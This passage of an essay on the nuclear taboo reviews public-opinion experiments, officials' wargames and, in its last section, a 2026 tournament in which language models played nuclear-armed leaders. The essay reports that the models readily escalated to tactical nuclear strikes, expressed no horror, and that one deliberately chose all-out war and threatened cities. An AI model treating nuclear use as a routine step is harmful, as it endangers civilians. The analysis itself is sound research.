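In the model above, the 20 points would measure moral cost and prudence together, so we cannot use them to distinguish Tannenwald's explanation from Schelling's. Press and colleagues tried to separate moral cost from prudence by asking people for their main reason. Among those who preferred the conventional strike when both strikes were equally effective, 35 per cent chose the danger of setting a precedent, and only 15 per cent said nuclear use would be immoral or uncivilised. This favours the tradition of non-use, the explanation Sagan already preferred.

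But respondents could give only one reason, so someone who thought the nuclear strike both wrong and dangerous had to leave one out. The percentages therefore show which reason people put first, not how much each reason mattered to them. The numbers are also small, since 15 per cent of that group is about 18 people. And people may have chosen the conventional strike out of distaste for the nuclear one, then picked the reason that sounded most sensible.

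In another version of the story, according to Pacific Standard, the nuclear strike would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians and the conventional one 100, though the nuclear strike was still twice as likely to work. Support for the nuclear strike fell well below its level in the equal-deaths version, but 39 per cent still favoured it. For these people, neither the norm against nuclear use nor noncombatant immunity was absolute.

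### A nuclear strike to stop a nuclear attack

The Syrian target complicates the result because terrorists were making nuclear bombs there, so a respondent who wanted as few nuclear explosions as possible had a reason to choose a nuclear strike. Suppose the terrorists would certainly explode a bomb in a city if the site survived. A nuclear strike that is 45 percentage points more likely to succeed than a conventional one prevents 0.45 city explosions on average but causes one explosion in Syria. Anyone who thinks the city explosion is more than 2.2 times as bad (1/0.45) should choose the nuclear strike, and might do so out of horror at nuclear weapons. Someone with a strict taboo would still refuse, because the rule forbids using a nuclear weapon whatever that would prevent.

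Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, removed this complication and also tested whether Americans were unusual. They told Americans, Britons, French people and Israelis that terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack on their own capital, or on Tel Aviv in the Israeli version. A conventional strike had a 45 per cent chance of destroying the laboratory, and a nuclear strike a 90 per cent chance. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing. In every country a majority or near majority supported the nuclear strike when it was more effective, and support fell as civilian deaths rose. The Israeli result has some independent support. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* describes a survey that found openness to nuclear use even though it included Israeli Arabs,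 who tend to be more dovish.

In the Libyan story, either strike would cause 2,700 casualties, and a successful terrorist attack would cause 3,000. If the attack is certain unless the laboratory is destroyed, the expected total, given each strike's chance of failure, is 2,700 + 0.55 × 3,000 = 4,350 for the conventional strike and 2,700 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 3,000 for the nuclear one. The expected total for doing nothing is also 3,000. A person who counted every life equally would therefore prefer the nuclear strike to the conventional one, but would see no gain in striking at all. Because the conventional strike was the worst of the three options, the scenario is a poor test of how much people will sacrifice to avoid nuclear use. People who valued their compatriots above foreigners had a much stronger reason to strike, and Dill and colleagues found that this preference and a taste for retribution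 both helped to explain who supported nuclear use.

### Preferring a strike and approving of it

In the Syrian experiment, 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when it was as effective as a conventional one, but 48 per cent said they would approve of it. At least 29 per cent would therefore have approved of a strike they would not have chosen. People may approve of a strike more readily than they would choose it because they trust the government to know more than they do, or because they are glad that the laboratory was destroyed.

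Joshua Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, found a similar gap when he asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran. While 53.7 per cent would approve of an American nuclear attack on an Iranian city, only 40.1 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war. When the alternative was to withdraw, about a third preferred the nuclear attack. Whether most Americans support nuclear use therefore depends on whether the question asks about approval or preference.

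Preference is better evidence than approval of whether people hold a norm, because it shows what they would choose when they had an alternative. Approval is more useful for judging whether voters would punish a president for ordering a nuclear strike. Together, the answers suggest that the American public would seldom demand a strike but might not punish one. This weakens one way a norm could restrain a leader who, like Nixon, does not share it.

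Approval levels can also shift between surveys. Schwartz twice asked Americans about the same American nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory, and 54 per cent approved in June 2021 but 63 per cent in December. Chance could account for much of the difference, but conclusions should still depend little on whether a figure falls just above or just below half. Differences between groups in the same experiment are more reliable.

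### When another country strikes

American leaders expected to lose their friends if they used nuclear weapons. Ridgway thought it might leave the country "friendless and isolated in a hostile world". To test this idea, Schwartz told about 800 Americans that a country had used a nuclear weapon to destroy an Islamic State bomb laboratory, unintentionally killing 1,000 civilians, and varied whether that country was the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan. Approval was 54 per cent for both the American and the French strike, about 44 per cent for the Pakistani one and 40 per cent for the Russian one. In India, 56 per cent approved of an Indian strike and almost as many of an American one, but significantly fewer approved of a Pakistani one. Across all his experiments, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear strikes by foreign states.

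Before running the surveys, Schwartz had publicly recorded the opposite prediction, that people would judge allies more harshly than their own government. This makes the result more credible, but it also means that he fitted his explanation to it afterwards. His explanation draws on a psychological theory that people regard violence as virtuous when it protects their own group. Forty-seven per cent of his American respondents called the American strike ethical. The model above treats morality as a reason against nuclear use, but for some of these people it may have been a reason in favour.

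Another of his experiments compared nuclear and conventional strikes on the same laboratory. Among Americans, 63 per cent approved of an American nuclear strike and 73 per cent of an American conventional one. For Russian strikes, the figures were about 47 and 49 per cent. Americans approved less of either kind of strike when Russia carried it out, but Russia's use of a nuclear weapon hardly lowered their approval further. With about 230 people in each group, however, chance could explain why using a nuclear weapon lowered approval by 10 points for the United States and only 2 for Russia.

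These results weaken the old fear of isolation but do not refute it. The Europeans who worried Eisenhower expected their own countries to become a battlefield, whereas Schwartz's respondents judged a single strike on terrorists or on a country without nuclear weapons. Schwartz also did not ask Europeans or Japanese, whose reactions American officials had feared most, how they would respond to an American strike.

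*The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) nevertheless concludes that no nuclear taboo exists. Schwartz compares a taboo to the prohibitions on incest and cannibalism, which people are not supposed even to consider breaking. By that standard the public plainly has none. But a survey is a poor test of whether people would consider a nuclear strike unprompted, because the questionnaire makes them consider one. Schwartz also concedes that his scenarios emphasised the benefits of a strike, that none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and that the people who still objected show "real atomic aversion". His evidence is therefore strong against the claim that the public holds an absolute prohibition, but much weaker against a norm that many people hold and some would give up for a large enough gain.

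He defends the use of difficult scenarios well. A norm is easy to keep when breaking it brings no benefit, and he points out that the American norm against torture failed once the attacks of September 2001 seemed to give a reason to break it.

### More weapons to choose from

Most of these experiments offered only nuclear and conventional weapons. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) asked 1,046 Americans to choose between pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. Each strike randomly combined one of six kinds of weapon with a 95 or 65 per cent chance of success and "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of casualties. Cyber attacks were the most popular, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike had a 95 per cent chance of success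 and a non-nuclear strike had a 65 per cent chance, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

In the Syrian experiment, an advantage of that size would probably have persuaded a majority. Allison and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the longer list of alternatives. They also note that earlier studies found less support for nuclear strikes on opponents that had nuclear weapons, as China and Russia do. Fear of retaliation may therefore account for some of what looks like a stronger norm. The vague casualty figures also weaken the comparison, because "a massive amount" may suggest far more deaths when the weapon is nuclear than when it is a computer virus.

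Yet respondents disliked chemical and biological weapons nearly as much as nuclear ones, and disliked all three much more than the other weapons. They seem to have reacted to weapons of mass destruction as a class, which looks like one of Tannenwald's constitutive effects. This suggests that the stigma is less specific to nuclear weapons than the phrase "nuclear taboo" implies.

### Why ordinary polls disagree

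Ordinary polls in Britain, France and the United States find much more opposition to nuclear use than the experiments do. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland, two scholars of nuclear politics, made this discrepancy a central criticism of *Kettles of Hawks*. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, answer that the two methods measure different things. In their account, polls record opinions, which are conscious and fairly abstract, while experiments put people in an imagined emergency and record attitudes, which are more emotional and closer to action. The distinction has a precedent in research on American soldiers in the Second World War, whose political opinions had little influence on how they did their duty.

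In their own poll, in January 2025, they asked 802 Italians to choose between two statements. Eighty-one per cent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use. Ten per cent chose the statement that they are merely more powerful and sometimes appropriate. The rest did not answer. Neither statement fit people who think the weapons are fundamentally different but acceptable in an extreme emergency, so the poll probably overstates how many Italians reject every use.

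Of the 81 per cent of Italians in the survey who said nuclear use was "always wrong", 51 per cent mentioned harm to civilians, 15 per cent retaliation, 8 per cent precedent and 8 per cent damage to the environment. Only 12 per cent called it immoral in itself, and 6 per cent called it illegal. These last two groups, who objected on principle, made up about 15 per cent of all the Italians surveyed.

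This suggests a simpler explanation for why polls and experiments disagree. Many people who say that nuclear use is always wrong appear to mean that its results are always terrible. When an experimenter describes a strike that would work and would kill no more civilians than the alternative, some of them change their minds. Their careful response to the chance of success looks more like calculation than a switch from reason to emotion, and Dill and colleagues replied to critics that respondents may be less emotional than people would be in a real crisis. Battistelli and Farruggia did not also give their Italian respondents a scenario, so their survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

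The Italian answers also show how much people's stated objections depend on the reasons available to them. Precedent was the main objection for 35 per cent in the American experiment but for only 8 per cent in Italy. Press and colleagues had made civilian deaths equal for both strikes, so people had little reason to mention those deaths. Neither figure measures how far prudence about precedent explains non-use in general.

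The two methods agree better on who supports nuclear use. Italians who favoured the death penalty and said they would take the law into their own hands were more likely to find nuclear use sometimes appropriate, much as retributive respondents were in *Kettles of Hawks*. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) also found that punitive Americans were especially susceptible to pressures towards nuclear use, and that opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of such use as projected American troop deaths rose.

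### From the public to the president

None of these respondents would have to give the order. A leader would bear responsibility for the deaths and live with the decision, as Truman did. A leader would also rarely have a reliable estimate of a strike's chance of success, such as 90 per cent.

Schwartz argues that public surveys are still evidence about leaders. He cites a review of 162 pairs of experiments in which a change to the scenario moved the public and elites in the same direction more than 98 per cent of the time. But two groups can move in the same direction from very different starting points. If a better chance of success raised support from 19 to 69 per cent among the public and from 2 to 10 per cent among officials, the review would count this as agreement. Such a pattern would fit Tannenwald's description of the taboo as "increasingly an elite phenomenon". That description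 also makes her claim harder to test with public surveys.

Public opinion can matter even if leaders do not share it. In another experiment that Schwartz cites, Israeli members of parliament were more willing to use military force when they learned that citizens supported it. But Inkstick notes that majority support for stronger gun control has had little effect on American federal law. How much public opinion influenced a nuclear decision would probably depend on how much time the leader had and whether the public knew that a strike was under discussion.

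Leaders act on what they believe the public thinks, and they may be wrong. As Schwartz points out, a president who expects fierce condemnation from allies may hold back even if allied publics would approve. Surveys that correct this belief could remove a restraint. Schwartz thinks public opinion is too weak a safeguard, so he proposes requiring an American president to get the vice president's approval for a nuclear first strike and the attorney general's certification that it is legal.

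## The Hiroshima choice restaged in Iran

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they approved of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Approval fell to 57 per cent by 2005 and 46 per cent by 2015, though pollsters did not always word the question the same way. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 35 per cent considered the bombings justified. Sagan and Sinclair (2024), in *What do Americans really think about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, report that scholars have cited the decline as evidence that the public gradually accepted a nuclear taboo.

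Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino thought the pollsters had asked too easy a question. Someone who condemns a bombing seventy years later gives nothing up, whereas in 1945 the alternative seemed to be an invasion of Japan that would kill many American soldiers. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) recreated that choice in a hypothetical war with Iran, devised more than ten years before the real war of 2026.

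### Twenty thousand soldiers or a city

In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a made-up news story in which the United States had imposed sanctions on Iran, Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, at an expected cost of 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to try to end the war. Some people read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Another group read about a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

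Sagan and Valentino wrote in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange with their critics, that 56 per cent of respondents had preferred the nuclear strike to the ground war when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians. The figure for the conventional bombing was 67 per cent. About 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, and approval hardly changed when the death toll rose to 2 million, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons*.

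In the same year, more Americans approved of a hypothetical strike that killed 2 million Iranians than of the real attacks on Japan. This supports the objection to the older polls. People who condemn the bombing of Hiroshima may be thinking of a friendly modern Japan, or may doubt that the bomb was needed to end the war, and neither thought would stop them from supporting a nuclear strike on a present enemy.

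A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. Respondents who believed in retribution were more likely to support the strike. Women were at least as willing as men to use nuclear weapons.

Sagan and Valentino called their experiment a conservative test, because a questionnaire cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. But the experiment could also have overstated support for a nuclear strike, since the story offered only two ways to continue the war.

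In June 2024 Sagan and Sinclair returned to the original case and asked 2,000 Americans the questions from a 1945 Roper poll on the atomic bombing of Japan. Thirty-seven per cent said the United States should not have used atomic bombs at all, up from 4 per cent in 1945. After a reminder that Japan had refused to surrender, only 46 per cent of this group, or about 17 per cent of the whole sample, chose to end the war at once and let Japan keep its government. Another 21 per cent of the sample had wanted to demonstrate the bomb on an unpopulated area first. When told that the demonstration had failed, 82 per cent of them chose to attack Japanese cities with atomic or conventional bombs.

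Of the whole sample, 41 per cent were eventually willing to drop an atomic bomb on a city, and more than a quarter did not know what they would do. Sagan and Sinclair's conclusion that most Americans still support the 1945 attacks therefore holds only for those who gave an opinion, about 55 per cent of whom would have bombed a city. In the follow-up questions, people who had refused to use the bomb learned that their policy had failed, but Sagan and Sinclair describe no matching question that challenged people who had favoured bombing from the start. The options they report also leave out an invasion, the alternative that defenders of the bombing usually have in mind.

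### How much of this concerns nuclear weapons

The Iranian scenario tests two norms at once, since the nuclear strike would violate both the norm against first use and noncombatant immunity. Comparing it with the conventional bombing separates the two norms, because both attacks would kill 100,000 civilians and save 20,000 soldiers. Support was 67 per cent for the conventional bombing and 56 per cent for the nuclear strike, so about 11 per cent of Americans would apparently support attacking the city with conventional bombs but not with a nuclear one.

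Forty-four per cent refused the nuclear strike. If everyone who would accept a nuclear strike would also accept a conventional one, then 33 of those 44, or three quarters, would have refused the conventional bombing too. Their opposition therefore need not have had anything to do with the weapon. Some of them may also have held the nuclear norm, but the experiment could not detect it because their objection to killing civilians was already enough to make them refuse.

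The 11 points are small compared with the aversion in the Syrian experiment when both strikes were equally likely to work. In that case people could reject nuclear weapons without giving anything up, while in the Iranian story rejecting the bomb meant losing 20,000 soldiers. The two results are compatible if many people are averse to nuclear weapons but few would sacrifice that many American lives to avoid using them.

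Respondents showed less support for noncombatant immunity. Two thirds preferred to bomb a city in order to frighten a government into surrender, which the laws of war forbid. Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public's commitment to this norm is "shallow".

To test how shallow the taboo is, the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues reran the Iranian story with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war went on. When the story gave no number and mentioned only political tension at home, 14 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. That share rose to 50 per cent when 40,000 soldiers' lives were at stake. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 15 to 36 per cent.

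These figures are lower than in 2015, when 56 per cent chose the smaller strike to save only 20,000 soldiers. The drop does not prove that the norm has grown stronger, because Sagan and Valentino used a representative sample, whereas the later respondents were highly educated paid volunteers on an online platform, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans.

Comparisons within the 2024 experiment are safer. If people traded Iranian civilians' lives for American soldiers' at a fixed rate and ignored any Iranian deaths in the ground war, then to save 20,000 soldiers by killing 100,000 civilians, they would have to accept five civilian deaths per soldier. To save only 100 soldiers, they would have to accept 1,000 civilian deaths per soldier, or 20,000 if the strike killed 2 million. Yet more than 20 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would save only 100 soldiers. Until projected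 American losses reached 8,000, support differed little between a strike that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill 2 million. Slovic and colleagues call this psychic numbing, meaning that feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims.

People did not value soldiers' lives consistently either. Fewer supported a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that would cut them from 8,000 to none, although both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers.

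So most of the people who chose the bomb were not carefully weighing the consequences. But about 70 per cent of preferences were for the ground war, and the people who chose it gave both moral reasons and reasons about consequences. Many wrote that killing civilians was morally unacceptable and that soldiers had knowingly accepted the risks of combat. Others feared that a strike would give other countries a justification for using their own nuclear weapons.

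### Asking about right and wrong first

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery suspected that the wording of the Iranian story had produced much of its result. The story did not mention law or ethics, and it made people choose between two bad options. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated the experiment with changes, asking 2,500 Americans about a saturation bombing strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and save 20,000 soldiers. Because the strike was not nuclear, the results concern noncombatant immunity directly and the nuclear norm only by analogy.

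OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, their own earlier account of the work, gives the main figures.

| How they put the question | Chose the strike |
|---|---|
| A choice of two options, with no mention of law or ethics | 57% |
| The same choice, after a question about whether attacking civilians is wrong | 46% |
| An open question about what the respondent would do as president | 34% |

The ethical question asked people how far they agreed that it is always wrong to attack civilians intentionally. It lowered support by 11 points, enough to turn a majority into a minority, even though it gave no argument or new information and the average includes people who disagreed with the statement.

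About 80 per cent agreed with that statement, somewhat or strongly. Since 46 per cent then chose the strike, at least a quarter of the group must have said that targeting civilians is always wrong and still chosen the strike. Carpenter and Montgomery read their results as proof that Americans care deeply about civilians, but Sagan and Valentino could cite the same group as proof that the commitment is shallow. Both readings are partly right, because many people sincerely hold the norm but would still break it to save 20,000 of their own soldiers.

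Support for the strike also varied with legal knowledge. Among people who wrongly thought that the law permits attacks on civilians, 72 per cent chose the strike, compared with 45 per cent of those who knew that such attacks are a war crime. This 27-point gap probably overstates what teaching people the law would achieve, because Carpenter and Montgomery could not assign knowledge at random, and people who know the laws of war may differ from others in education or politics. Four fifths of respondents already knew the right answer, so teaching could correct only the remaining fifth.

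The open question produced the largest drop, which is also the hardest to interpret. Nearly half of these respondents rejected both options in the story. They wanted to negotiate, to withdraw, to bomb only military targets or never to have entered the war. This shows that the original format hid a good deal of reluctance. But Sagan and Valentino designed the story to find out what people do when they must choose between the two options, and a person who answers "negotiate" has not made that choice.

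The open answers also contained less vengefulness than Sagan and Valentino had reported. In *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), Carpenter counted comments that Iranians deserved what they got or that America should "bomb them all". Such comments made up 12 per cent of the explanations from people who favoured the strike, and 6 per cent when the question itself was open. People are evidently far more likely to agree that a population shares the blame than to say so unprompted.

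*Breaking Bad?* (2020), a companion paper, reversed the order and asked about the law after the story. According to UMass Amherst's summary, people who had just considered bombing the Iranian city were much more likely to say that bombing civilians is legal. Since thinking about the law first makes people less willing to bomb, neither order gives a neutral measurement of Americans' views.

### Which reminders survive an argument

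In their published exchange, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, the two teams disagreed about how strong the norm is but agreed that researchers should look for ways to strengthen it. Sagan and Valentino wrote that the public's instincts disturbed them too, and that future research should try to find what would weaken those instincts.

*Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes a 2025 experiment in which Sagan and Valentino tested arguments that Americans might hear in a crisis. They paired arguments against using nuclear weapons with arguments for it, because in a real debate each side answers the other. Most messages had small effects, which the counterarguments largely cancelled. Legal and moral arguments reduced support for nuclear use much less than a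 warning that American use would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. That warning lowered support even after people had read the counterargument.

This favours Schelling's account of the tradition over Tannenwald's taboo, at least for the public, and agrees with the reasons people gave in the Syrian experiment. It does not contradict Carpenter and Montgomery's 11 points, because the two studies used different methods. Carpenter and Montgomery had people state their own moral view about killing civilians and presented no counterargument. Sagan and Valentino gave people someone else's argument about nuclear weapons, followed by an opponent's reply. People are probably more attached to a principle they have just affirmed themselves.

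Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that vivid detail about the harm nuclear weapons do lowered support for using them, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. The effect of retaliation is deterrence, which doesn't require a norm. The effect of vivid detail is harder to classify, because the detail may prompt a moral objection or may only make people notice harm that the figure of 100,000 deaths had not conveyed. Psychic numbing would explain why a description lowers support when a number does not.

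Context can also raise support. After their first choice, Slovic and colleagues offered everyone the same three options: the ground war, a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and one that would kill 2 million. Among people who had earlier seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 28 to 40 per cent. Many switched because the smaller strike now looked like the lesser evil, and one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had seen the smaller strike first, support stayed at 32 per cent. The groups differed by 8 points despite having the same options, so an adviser who opens with an extreme plan could make a lesser nuclear strike easier to accept without arguing for it.

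### A norm that needs a reminder

If support for bombing a city falls when somebody mentions ethics, people must have some ethical belief to be reminded of. But the belief lacks the "taken-for-grantedness" that Tannenwald ascribes to a mature taboo, since someone who had fully absorbed the prohibition would not need reminding. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the public differs from national security officials partly because it seldom thinks about nuclear weapons and knows little about them. If so, ordinary people may hold the norm sincerely without having worked out what it requires, as with many of their opinions on subjects they rarely think about.

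The reminder may well account for some of the 11 points by creating pressure to be consistent. A person who has just told a researcher that attacking civilians is always wrong may feel foolish choosing to attack them a minute later. But politicians who have publicly condemned the killing of civilians come under the same pressure, and it is one of the ordinary ways norms restrain people.

In the model above, only the moral cost stops a state from using the bomb for a gain of 11. If that cost counts only when somebody mentions it, the decision depends on who is present and whether they raise it.

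Carpenter and Montgomery argue that their version of the survey is the realistic one because, in a real war, human rights groups, generals, members of Congress and international organisations would all bring up the laws of war. The Korean minutes partly support them, since even Dulles raised "the moral problem" in the National Security Council, whereas the original questionnaire mentioned no such objections.

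They also heard both sides. Bedell Smith told the same Council that the allies would forgive a quick victory, and a president asking the public to accept a nuclear strike would certainly talk about the soldiers it would save. The 2025 experiment, which included arguments and replies, therefore resembles a long public debate more closely than either version of the Iranian story does. In that experiment, moral reminders had little effect and were weaker than the fear of setting a precedent.

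A separate question is whether troops would carry out the order. In June 2025, while Israel and then the United States were striking Iranian nuclear facilities, Carpenter's research group asked 750 American veterans and serving troops whether they would obey an order to take part in a nuclear attack on a civilian city. According to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*, 44 per cent said they would obey and 42 per cent said they would refuse. Most of the rest were reluctant or wanted to know more, for instance whether the enemy had used a nuclear weapon first. Refusing is much easier in a survey than under military discipline, so the 42 per cent figure is probably too high. The question also specified that the target was a city of civilians and mentioned no American lives that the attack would save, so it is a poor guide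 to what they would do in the Iranian scenario.

Support in the survey for the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons also fell by 10 points as the bombing went on. If each of the survey's three phases had about 250 respondents, the drop is only slightly larger than chance would produce, but it suggests that a real crisis can make people more cautious without a researcher reminding them of a norm.

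A president may not allow time for public debate. One who decided within hours, and as secretly as Westmoreland's staff planned for Khe Sanh, would hear only the reminders a few advisers chose to give.

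## Simulated crises played by officials and by language models

*The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar by the political scientist Reid Pauly, points out that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Pauly turned instead to wargames, in which players act for governments in an invented crisis.

### What American officials said after their games

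Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied 26 American political-military wargames held between 1958 and 1972. Senior civilians and officers took part, including McGeorge Bundy. They faced a nuclear-armed opponent in only some of the games. The players decided against nuclear attacks and then discussed their reasons at length. The government was more willing to release these discussions than records of real crises because the events were imaginary.

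Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the number of games in which players mentioned each reason. One game could produce several.

| Reason against nuclear use | Games (of 26) | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 | Deterrence |
| No tactical need | 9 | Military utility |
| Reputation | 8 | Depends on why others would object |
| Ethics | 3 | Taboo |
| Precedent | 1 | Tradition of non-use |

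Ludvik, who elsewhere in the review puts the ethics count at two, concludes that few policymakers can have shared a taboo. There is even less evidence that they followed a tradition of non-use. Officials hardly mentioned precedent, though many respondents in the Syrian experiment gave it as their main reason.

In five games, fear of retaliation was the only reason players gave for not using nuclear weapons, and in another the only reason was lack of tactical need. Whenever players cited reputation, ethics or precedent, they also gave another reason, so the records cannot show that any of these would have been enough on its own. The eight mentions of reputation are as hard to classify as moral or self-interested as Dulles's worries about the allies in 1953.

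Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, for example, players worried about escalation but also saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. Pauly counted this only as deterrence. In another game, DETEX, the designers had tried to make small tactical weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, yet the players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly marked the case as ambiguous, though it looks like good evidence for Mueller's view that the weapons have little use. Alternatively, officials who disliked the bomb may have found no good targets for it, as Tannenwald suspected happened in Korea.

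Low counts for ethics could mean that officials had no moral objection, or that they had one but preferred to talk about something else, as the JASON scientists did. The title of a 2021 article on political-military games at RAND in the 1950s, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes the second possibility. Many of RAND's players had fled from or lived through the Second World War, and few of them were cavalier about nuclear war.

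Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. This difference in the level of caution is compatible with the paired experiments that Schwartz cites. It fits Tannenwald's description of the taboo as an elite phenomenon, but the officials' stated reasons suggest that expertise explains it better. People who had spent years thinking about Soviet retaliation may have found it easier to imagine.

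### What a game leaves out

John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games devised by Schelling, said during the Cuban missile crisis that the crisis showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". But players know that a game has no real victims, which affects some reasons for restraint more than others.

A game can easily reproduce retaliation, because the other side can strike back before it ends. The harm from a bad precedent would come years later, after the game is over. A conscientious player may still consider that harm, but finding only one mention of precedent in 26 games is weak evidence against Schelling.

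Moral objections should also be weaker in a simulation, since nobody dies. The officials held back anyway, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation and the low military utility of nuclear weapons were enough to stop them, or that they were morally reluctant even in an imaginary war. Their reputations were still at stake, though, because an official who ordered a nuclear strike had to explain it to colleagues afterwards.

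A short game also cannot reproduce the pressures towards nuclear use that may build up over years of killing in a real war. Biggs (2024) argues that long wars erode ethical standards and bring out a desire for revenge and domination, so leaders may come to consider what they once thought irrational or unthinkable. By contrast, *Politically Unthinkable* criticises scenarios of nuclear use for leaving out the political difficulty of crossing the threshold. A game may therefore make nuclear use look harder or easier than it would be, depending on what its designers omit.

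Games are better at showing how people argue. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) describe a wargame as a way to study human judgment under pressure, and they value the discussion afterwards because it reveals why players acted as they did. Their article responds to a newer kind of game that has no human players.

### Payne's tournament

Language models are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. The two countries were fictional but resembled the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1960. Newer models have since replaced all three.

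The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At the nuclear levels, a random accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

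In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side escalated to the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher. Each model played 14 games.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because accidents escalated a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

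The column for tactical use somewhat overstates how often models fired a weapon. The scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so a model that only made the threat also counts as having passed the tactical level. Payne mentions three cases in which a strategic threat did not have its full effect because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes were also much rarer per decision than per game. The models made about 650 choices, and Payne counts 28 at the tactical level or higher before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had gone that far on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11 per cent of choices.

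Still, the models' statements do not suggest a taboo. Payne found that they treated tactical nuclear use as a normal next step in escalation and recognised a serious barrier only before all-out war. None expressed horror. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, because it confined its strikes to military targets, avoided cities and described its actions as controlled, while Gemini threatened to attack population centres. GPT-5.2's limits resemble noncombatant immunity more than the nuclear taboo, since they concerned the target rather than the weapon.

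GPT-5.2 also changed its behaviour when there was a deadline, reaching the tactical level in all eight games with a deadline but in only one of six open-ended games. Payne suspects that its restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that this training set a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. The loss of restraint also fits the model above, which predicts that restraint based on prudence will disappear when there is no future to protect.

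But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, players read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". This was the scenario in which Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In another, players read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that they had to consider all options when facing national annihilation. A player that then used a nuclear weapon was acting on a suggestion in its instructions. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

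The rules rewarded escalation as well. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Strategic threats gained their full value only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a model could win by devastating an opponent that still had nuclear weapons. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score.

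The scenarios also left out the kind of allied pressure that worried Eisenhower. In Payne's alliance scenario, allies threaten to defect if the leader looks weak, not if the leader uses the bomb. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which is less surprising when concessions lose territory and supporters. But the rules cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 usually held back under the same rules in the open-ended games. It did so even though it lost all four that it played against other models.

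### The same decision in Japanese

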